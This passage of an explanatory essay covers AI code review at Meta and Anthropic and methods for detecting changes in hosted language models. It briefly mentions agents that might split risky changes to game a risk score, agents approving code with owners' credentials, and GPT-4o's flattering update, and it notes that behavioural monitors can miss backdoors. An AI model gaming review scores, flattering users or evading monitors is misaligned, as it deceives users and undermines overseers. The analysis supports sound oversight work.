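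CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added tests that check a specific value in every field. It also began to require staged release for these files. Each new rule now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with time to collect measurements in between. These files help protect customers against new attacks, so the last group gets that protection later. CrowdStrike also now lets customers choose where and when they receive the updates, so a hospital can weigh the risk of a new attack against the risk of a bad file.

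## Which changes need a human reader, and can AI review the rest?

Staged release does little to prevent harm that nobody notices or that a revert can't undo, so a team has to catch the faults that cause such harm before the merge. If people can read only some of the changes, the team must choose which ones, and it needs a way to find out how many faults get through in the rest.

### How Meta's RADAR works

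Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) when its reviewers fell behind the growing volume of diffs. As Adams and colleagues describe it, RADAR merges a diff without a human reader only if the diff passes several stages. A diff that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer.

How a diff is reviewed depends first on its source. Some tools generate diffs by applying a fixed rule, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one. Engineers approve the rule once, and no AI reviewer then reads the individual diffs. An AI model's output varies, so RADAR examines AI-written diffs one by one. Many come from RACER, an agent that does routine jobs such as deleting unused code. Each job has a runbook, a stored prompt that specifies what to change and within what limits.

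Eligibility rules then exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial reporting law, and anything that already needs an extra review. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must also have had no production incidents (faults that harm the live service), few reverts and few rejections by people. Two runbooks that make identical changes can be treated differently because one has a history of reverts. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", because Meta doesn't want agents editing its test systems unsupervised.

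Next, a machine-learning model scores how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. A diff from a runbook with a strong record qualifies if it is among the safest 50%. The default cutoff is the safest 20% for diffs from other AI sources and the safest 5% for diffs that people write. Each part of Meta can set its own cutoffs, and one has in effect switched off the score for automated diffs.

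A language model then sorts each part of the diff into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, and risky ones, such as a logic error or a security flaw. It can approve the diff only if it finds no risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. After some final automated checks, an approved AI diff waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. RADAR also limits how many diffs each runbook can merge in a day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000, to reduce the damage if a runbook suddenly goes wrong.

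If RADAR verifies an engineer's own diff, the engineer can merge it immediately and a colleague reads it afterwards. If the diff also passes a stricter test, nobody has to read it.

### How much a risk score helps

To illustrate the score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 diffs include 100 that would cause one:

| | Diffs | Would cause an incident | Rate |
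| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

A flagged diff is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous diffs they read, they will prevent 30 incidents by reading the flagged diffs and about five by reading 10,000 diffs at random.

Nobody reads the other 40 dangerous diffs, so reading the flagged ones more carefully won't catch them. Reviewers will also see about 166 harmless diffs for every dangerous one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

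The score can also go out of date, because it reflects Meta's past incidents and a new agent may fail in new ways. If developers reward agents for merging quickly, the agents might learn to split a risky change into small diffs that each get a good score.

### What RADAR's record shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Its diffs had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs.

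This doesn't show that AI review is as good as human review, because RADAR selects diffs that are unlikely to cause incidents whoever reviews them. In the example above, unflagged diffs have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of flagged ones before any review. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and sources with bad records, so its incident rate could be very low even if its AI reviewer were useless. Adams and colleagues write that their comparison is "not a causal estimate" and point out that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random.

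Adams and colleagues calculate both rates out of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If the reverts and incidents all came from diffs it did merge, dividing by merged diffs would raise the revert rate from a third to about 54% of the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate from a fiftieth to about a thirty-first, but RADAR's diffs would still look much safer.

Meta later relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety held up, but they give only overall rates, so the average could hide a rise after the change.

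The median RADAR diff also spent 35% less time in review than the median diff reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues report that the total time to close a diff fell by well over 100%, which is impossible if taken literally. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, interprets this as closing diffs 3.3 times as fast, or in about 70% less time. Easy diffs would probably have closed sooner anyway.

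Meta could test the AI reviewer properly by sending people a random share of the diffs that RADAR is about to approve, then comparing what happens to those diffs with what happens to the rest. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day and approves about 60% of them, so even 1% of the approved diffs would give people about 150 to read on a day that busy.

### Sampling the changes nobody read

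A team can also estimate how many faults get through by having people read a random sample of the changes merged without human review. If 0.1% of those changes were faulty, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contained no faults would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if the readers find no faults in 3,000 changes, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. If they find none in a sample of another size, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes read.

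At ten minutes per change, reading the sample takes 500 hours. Reading everything Anthropic merged on its busiest day in September would take ten times as long. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of changes, so sampling saves a larger share of the reading time as agents write more code.

But a rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since it means 30 faulty changes a day out of 30,000. Unflagged diffs in the example above cause incidents at a rate of 0.044%, and about a quarter of the time, a sample of 3,000 would include none of the diffs that cause them. Sampling can quickly expose an AI reviewer that is doing badly, but to show that serious faults are rarer than 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 changes and find no serious faults.

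The readers' mistakes weaken the result further. If they notice only half of the faults, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The result also goes out of date when the team changes the AI reviewer or the agents that write the code, so the team has to keep sampling.

### How many faults do AI reviewers miss?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the best AI reviewer in the tests by Yang and colleagues. With its five highest-ranked comments on each change, it identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only later. These rates average about 72%, up from 48% for the best-known Anthropic model of five months earlier, so newer models may well do better still. A review cost about $3. AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on the two company codebases.

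Those tests didn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. They also found that misleading descriptions or comments in the code fooled some AI reviewers, and that the reviewers seldom ran the code to check.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports much lower detection rates, with the best systems catching about a third of known defects. The AI reviewers it tested couldn't run code or use other tools, which probably explains part of the gap. The one possible exception is Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product whose design is secret. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how often its comments are useful could therefore choose one that misses most defects.

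AI models vary widely in how many security faults they catch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The weakest model caught 32.5% and the strongest 78.1%. Specialized security tools didn't always help. OpenAI's lowered detection by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because of cases where it reported nothing, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

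A reviewer that decides what merges must catch bad code without blocking good code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of error. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and how much effort it used.

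In the best case, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that for a team where one patch in six is wrong, this reviewer would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% with no reviewer to about 91%.

The reviewers may have been better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may have checked for behaviour that the original request didn't specify. The request clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted one of those, but six is too few to give a reliable rate. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect. A team that looks only at the AI reviewer's verdict would miss those warnings.

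None of these studies gave people the same changes under the same conditions, so they don't show whether human reviewers would have missed more. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares the two directly on instruction files, the written rules for how coding agents should work in a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. People more often pointed out that something was missing, outdated or unjustified, while the AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references. When the researchers gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project, each raised less than 4% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

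Instruction files aren't code, and the scoring was strict about what counted as the same concern. Still, AI reviewers are probably weaker where nobody has written down the right answer. Many product changes are like this, because somebody has to decide whether the product should do the new thing at all.

All these tests concern ordinary mistakes, and a deliberately hidden fault is harder to find than an accident.

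### Several reviews by the same model

According to Wang, the Claude Code team has several agents look for bugs in each pull request in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. An unresolved finding from this review or the security review blocks the merge. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, even if the classifier rates the change as low risk.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks both because reviewing less saves no time overall if people spend the freed time fixing bad code.

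From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. Claude probably also got better at writing code over those months, and no comparison team kept its old review process. A team can also fix a bad change with another change, which doesn't count as a revert.

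Before its launch, Anthropic's code review product had raised the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. The launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, described approval as "still a human call", but the Claude Code team now merges some pull requests with no human approval.

One objection to this process is that Claude writes most of the code and does all the AI reviews. Suppose four reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, fewer than 1% of faults get past all four, but if they all miss the same faults, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case, because they share much of their training. Also, without a separate specification, the reviewer can only judge the code against itself.

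Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a second model, or the same one again, read it without running it and returned a final version:

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed by reviewer | Broken by reviewer | Correct after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
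| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |

Claude gained nothing overall from reviewing its own work, which fits the objection. But GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke many more correct solutions. GPT-5.5 also fixed most of its own failures. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it had written the code. The problems were short programming puzzles, and ten failures are too few to show whether a different model would find more of Claude's mistakes.

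*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides better evidence of shared mistakes. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, and compared which errors different reviews found. When Claude reviewed the material twice in separate sessions, both reviews found 52% of the errors that either one found. When the second reviewer was a model from another company, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Together, one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude.

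Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using different models. Song also couldn't verify some records of Claude's reviews. Still, the 52% overlap suggests that a second reading by the same model finds some new errors, although far fewer than if the two readings were independent.

Public records can't settle this because they rarely show which model wrote the code or the review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests, then giving the pull requests to the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

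Until someone has done that, a team has good reason to use a second model if it is as capable as the first. But the extra reviews may not be the best use of money. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, using several agents raised detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore the code more thoroughly raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more.

### Does AI review help people keep up?

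*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how AI has changed reviewers' work at a large software company. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 24 developers and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Among respondents, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

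People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. But 68% of respondents said AI made their reviews faster, and 78% said it made them better. Reviewers may be finishing each change sooner and then finding more changes waiting. They may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

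Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and the purpose of a change, where people seem to have an advantage over AI. But Newman and colleagues found that people also make this shift because they have no time to read closely. Nearly half (46%) worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. Authors were also less able to explain their changes, a problem that 49% of respondents ran into more often than before and 26% less often.

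The survey went to developers who had recently commented on code, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Developers with strong views about review may have been more likely to respond.

### Should a person still have to approve every change?

At one extreme, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. At the other, guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request, as Newman and colleagues note.

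In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus makes the strongest case against mandatory human review, arguing that agents can now meet every goal of review, from finding bugs to explaining the code to newcomers, at lower cost. Monperrus considers having people review everything that agents write the worst arrangement, because reviewers who can't keep up approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, which delays the team without providing assurance about the code. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code, with people approving only high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

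This argument is partly convincing, because human reviewers do approve many changes without comment and have never been especially good at finding bugs. But much of Monperrus's evidence concerns how well agents write code, which is a different skill from finding faults in it. Monperrus also lists a controlled comparison of human and AI reviewers as future work, so the claim that agents find defects at least as well as people is still a prediction.

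Finding defects may not be the main purpose of code review. Houck argues that review is also how teams share knowledge, train junior engineers and come to own the code together. If software takes over the reading, a team may not notice for some time that it has lost these things. Houck's research found that developers want AI to flag risky changes and do routine checks, but don't want it to merge code or take final responsibility. Houck accepts RADAR's approach of saving human attention for the changes that need it, as long as teams monitor the effect on shared knowledge.

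Laycock (2026), replying to Houck in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, shares these goals but thinks review comes too late to achieve them. By the time a pull request exists, somebody has already chosen a design and built it. Laycock would have engineers design together and program in pairs, and would reserve review for exceptions, such as a change that crosses a security boundary or one the team isn't confident about. Laycock uses the phrase "automating the ceremony" for merely replacing the human reviewer with an AI in the old process.

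Laycock's proposal depends on teams having those earlier conversations. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said authors now discussed designs with them less before submitting a change, and 20% disagreed. Some teams wait until the pull request to discuss a design because an agent can build a trial version faster than people can hold a meeting. A team that gives up review without starting to design together would lose the benefits that both Laycock and Houck want to keep.

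Even where people still review code, they are already giving each line less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on others. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. If people were writing about as many comments as before, that growth alone would cut the rate to about a third.

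Monperrus, Houck and Laycock would all let routine changes merge with less human attention and keep people for the risky ones, though their titles suggest more disagreement. Even changes that look routine need a human reader if they could cause harm that a revert can't undo, or if they alter the tests, specifications or review rules. Every later decision to skip a human reader depends on those tests, specifications and rules.

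Accountability is harder to settle with evidence. Monperrus compares an AI reviewer to the automated tests that already block bad releases without a named person responsible for each result. But people decide in advance what a test requires, whereas an AI reviewer makes a new judgement about each change. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever merges a change responsible for it even if nobody else has read it.

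That isn't enough for organisations that require separation of duties, where the person who makes a change can't also approve it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course for its customers, teaches that duties are separated only if the system requires a person's approval. A rule requiring one approval doesn't ensure this, because GitHub can count a bot's. The course recommends assigning human owners to all the code, requiring an owner's approval, and cancelling that approval whenever someone adds new code. Agents must also have no access to the owners' credentials, or they could approve changes in an owner's name.

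These settings can prove that a person approved a change, but not that the person understood it. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey had practical suggestions for this. The two measures they most often rated among the most helpful were having authors review their own changes before submitting them and telling reviewers what a change is for and why the author made it that way.

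## How can one tell that a model has changed?

A company that uses another company's model over the internet can't inspect the developer's changes. It sends text to a named model and receives text back, and the answers may look much the same after a change. To detect a change, the company has to compare the model's current behavior with its earlier behavior. Developers need the same comparison for their own models, because they can't tell what a change in weights does by reading the weights.

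### Four kinds of drift

Suppose a shop uses a rented model to decide which customers' emails qualify for a refund, and after a year more of its decisions are wrong. There are four possible causes, and people call all of them drift:

| What changed | Example | How the shop could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | The shop expands to Spain, and many emails now arrive in Spanish | Compare recent emails with older ones |
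| The right answers | The shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, so some refusals that used to be right are now wrong | Have people check recent decisions |
| How the developer serves the model (version drift) | The developer stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, which is called quantisation | Send old prompts again and compare the answers |
| Which model the name refers to (product drift) | The developer redirects requests to a newer model | Send old prompts again and compare the answers |

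*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a 13-month audit of models that screen startups for investors, distinguishes the last two kinds and points out that a single response reveals neither. But comparing many responses can reveal them. When the shop resends its old prompts, the inputs and the right answers are the same as before, so any difference beyond chance comes from the developer's side. The comparison usually can't show whether the developer replaced the model or only served it differently.

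An outsider who can only query the model can't see the first two kinds of change, because they depend on the shop's emails and its refund policy. The shop will miss them too if it tests the model only with old prompts. For example, a model that handles Spanish badly will keep passing a test written in English.

### Rerunning the same prompts

The simplest check is to keep a set of prompts with known answers, run them regularly and compare the scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

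Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguished what a model can do from what it does given a particular prompt. The June version was worse at following the instruction to return only code. It put formatting marks around the code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks in a revised version of their study, the results showed that GPT-4 had become better at programming, with its pass rate rising from 52% in March to 70% in June.

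The result on primes is also weaker than it looks. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology also tested composite numbers (those with smaller factors) and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". The revised study uses 500 of each and still shows the fall from 84% to 51%. But about two-thirds of the composite numbers in its range are even or end in 5. A program that checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would also score about 84%. The match may be a coincidence, but the drop needn't reflect any loss of mathematical ability.

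In June, the formatting marks GPT-4 added to its code still broke products that ran the code directly. AI as Normal Technology accepts that changed behaviour and lost ability can affect users in much the same way. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a new prompt or a line of code that removes the marks can often fix changed behaviour.

Scores can also hide changes, because new mistakes can offset new correct answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. A model's output is partly random, so some answers will differ even if the model has not changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% to 7.0% of the answers differed.

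### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A model's answers vary randomly, so each prompt has a distribution of possible answers, some more likely than others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare these whole distributions. They collect one sample of answers from a trusted baseline and another from the service under test, then use a two-sample test to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

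Their test measures the distance between the samples with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *k* is a measure of how similar two answers are, then:

MMD = (average *k* within the old sample) + (average *k* within the new sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples)

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the three terms cancel. Suppose the refund model used to approve a certain email 90% of the time and now approves it 60%. Let *k* be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

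Two small samples will be some distance apart by chance, even if the model hasn't changed. To find out how much, the tester can mix the two samples together, split them at random many times and measure the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the one between the original samples, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

The test detected a median of 77.4% of deliberate alterations, such as quantisation, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1.

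The test did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be quite large, even at a reputable provider, because different software was running them. The weights were the same but the answers differed, so whether this counts as a false alarm depends on whether the customer wants to detect changes in the weights or in the answers.

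*DiFR* (2025) summarises a later method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 times per prompt, and ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by probability. If the models match, all ranks are equally likely. This method works only for models whose weights the tester can obtain.

### Watching a single token

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. These logarithms contain much more information than the token itself. Someone who sees them can notice immediately that a token's probability has fallen from 90% to 85%, but would need hundreds of answers to notice this from the chosen tokens alone.

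Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. The probabilities wobble slightly from one request to the next, partly because the service processes each request alongside other people's. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests, before and after, and takes the average size of the differences:

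S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i. Random splits again show how large S could be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models and measured how well each detection method separated changed models from unchanged ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

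| Method | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.878 |
| Distribution test on 25 prompts | $146 | 0.670 |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |

Monitoring costs 14 cents a year, so one person can watch a whole market. The team checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Of the four providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. But only 23% of the services available to the team through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the token probabilities that the checks need.

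A newer method needs only the model's answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose its most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same result. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost tied, and the answer flips between them. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers stops appearing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds such prompts by trying many short ones three times each. It then samples five of them 50 times for a baseline. To test the model later, it runs each of the five three times.

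Fifteen answers are enough because getting three identical answers on each of five prompts is so unlikely by chance. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, three requests all give the same answer a quarter of the time. The chance of this on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year and achieve an AUC of 0.9. In the same comparison, the distribution test cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, even with improved settings.

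Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found tied prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services. In a separate trial, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One of these matches a public notice from Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This is product drift, and a customer who hadn't read the notice would have kept using the old name.

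### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Each of these tests compares two points in time, but a customer wants to keep checking. Suppose the shop tests its model every day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% over 30 days (1 − 0.95^30) and nearly 100% over a year.

The shop could demand stronger evidence each day. If it allows each test a 0.17% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 30 days is back to 5%. But each test will then miss more real changes, and the shop has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues avoided false alarms in their hourly checks by flagging a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

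### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets testers check the evidence as it arrives and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works as a series of bets that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the bettor can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that it has.

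Suppose the shop worries that its model has become ruder to customers. It takes a series of emails and gets a reply to each from both the old version and the current one. A judge who doesn't know which is which picks the ruder reply in each pair, tossing a coin if they are equally rude. If nothing has changed, the judge will pick the current version's reply half the time.

The shop starts with an imaginary dollar and each time bets 40% of its money that the judge will pick the current model's reply. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. With equal chances these average to 1, so the bet is fair. Here is one possible run, in which the shop loses only the second and seventh bets:

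| Comparisons so far | Latest bet | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | won | $1.40 |
| 2 | lost | $0.84 |
| 6 | won | $3.23 |
| 7 | lost | $1.94 |
| 13 | won | $14.58 |
| 14 | won | $20.41 |

The shop raises the alarm once it has $20. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, a gambler could start with $1, quit on reaching $20 and make money on average from fair bets, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole series of checks, however long it lasts. For a different false alarm rate α, the threshold is 1/α dollars.

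The size of the bets affects how quickly the shop detects a change. If the current model's reply is the ruder one 80% of the time, bets of 40% will take the shop to $20 after about 18 comparisons on average. If the figure is only 60%, the losses from bets of 40% slightly outweigh the wins in the long run, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that the shop never reaches $20. Bets of 20% would eventually take it there, after about 150 comparisons on average. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on the earlier comparisons to choose each bet.

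A later change is harder to detect because the shop loses money on its bets before the change happens. After 50 wins and 50 losses, betting 40% of its money each time, the shop would have about $0.00016 left and would need about 70 comparisons to detect a change that would have taken 18 at the start. It could start again with a new dollar, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A bettor that learns from past results loses less, since it bets very little when it sees no pattern.

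Richter and colleagues tried their test on three small models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 samples, it detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the versions closest to the original, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

Betting tests also let the tester ignore small changes. In effect, the bettor pays a small fee on every bet and profits only if the change is larger than the chosen tolerance. Even when the fee allowed only for a change in sampling settings, the test detected that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks had made a model more toxic. The largest shift came from training on a mixture of tasks that included describing code in words and detecting stereotypes, and it exceeded the shift in a version tuned to refuse fewer requests.

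### Changes that the developers' own tests missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI knew it had changed the model, so a change detector would not have helped. The company lacked a measurement that would have stopped the release. Its staff also talk to each new model before launch, but those conversations didn't stop the release either. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the model's flattery in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The changes needed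 to be tested together, like code changes that are safe separately but faulty in combination.

In August and September 2025, the behaviour of Anthropic's models changed without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude. The first sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next token.

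The misrouting began on August 5 and affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Even if every one of those requests had produced a wrong answer, a test score would have dropped by less than one point. A monitor that sent 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of hitting no misrouted ones. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic greatly increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour two days later. The system also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

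Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases, but the scores were too noisy to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service, but its tests at first failed to reproduce the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

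Many small checks on live traffic would probably have caught the misrouting sooner than occasional large benchmark runs, but only if the checks had reached the affected servers. User complaints were an important part of the evidence in both the misrouting and the Claude Code case.

### From "changed" to "worse"

A token-probability monitor may raise an alarm because the developer moved the model to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think customers should hear about any systematic change, since even a harmless one can stop researchers from reproducing a result. For the shop, however, the alarm is mainly a reason to run a more expensive test of whether refund decisions are still right.

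*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting for that second test. An AI judge first estimates whether only the old version or only the new one answered each prompt correctly. People then label prompts one at a time until there is enough evidence that accuracy has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, fallen by more than that, or stayed within it. A poor judge makes the test slower, but the chance of a wrong decision stays within the chosen limit.

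Zhou and colleagues show that concentrating human checks on the prompts the judge is unsure about, which is meant to save labels, can increase the number needed. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version got a prompt right, when in fact only the old one did. If people rarely check prompts the judge is this sure about, each one they do check has to count for many others, so a single mistake like this could wipe out a large bet. The bettor must therefore keep every bet small, and the evidence builds up slowly. With the standard method, which favours uncertain prompts, the number of labels needed went up as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

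A test that reaches a verdict more often can also be wrong more often. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the gap in accuracy between two groups of people. Calculating the margin of error differently, from the same data, raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, so the share of verdicts that were wrong rose from about 4% to about 10%.

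### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can detect only changes that affect what it measures. If a developer makes answers shorter by encouraging the model to stop earlier, a monitor that checks only the first token may miss the change. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The test also needs a way to score the behaviour. Rudeness is fairly easy to score, but nobody has a reliable score for deception.

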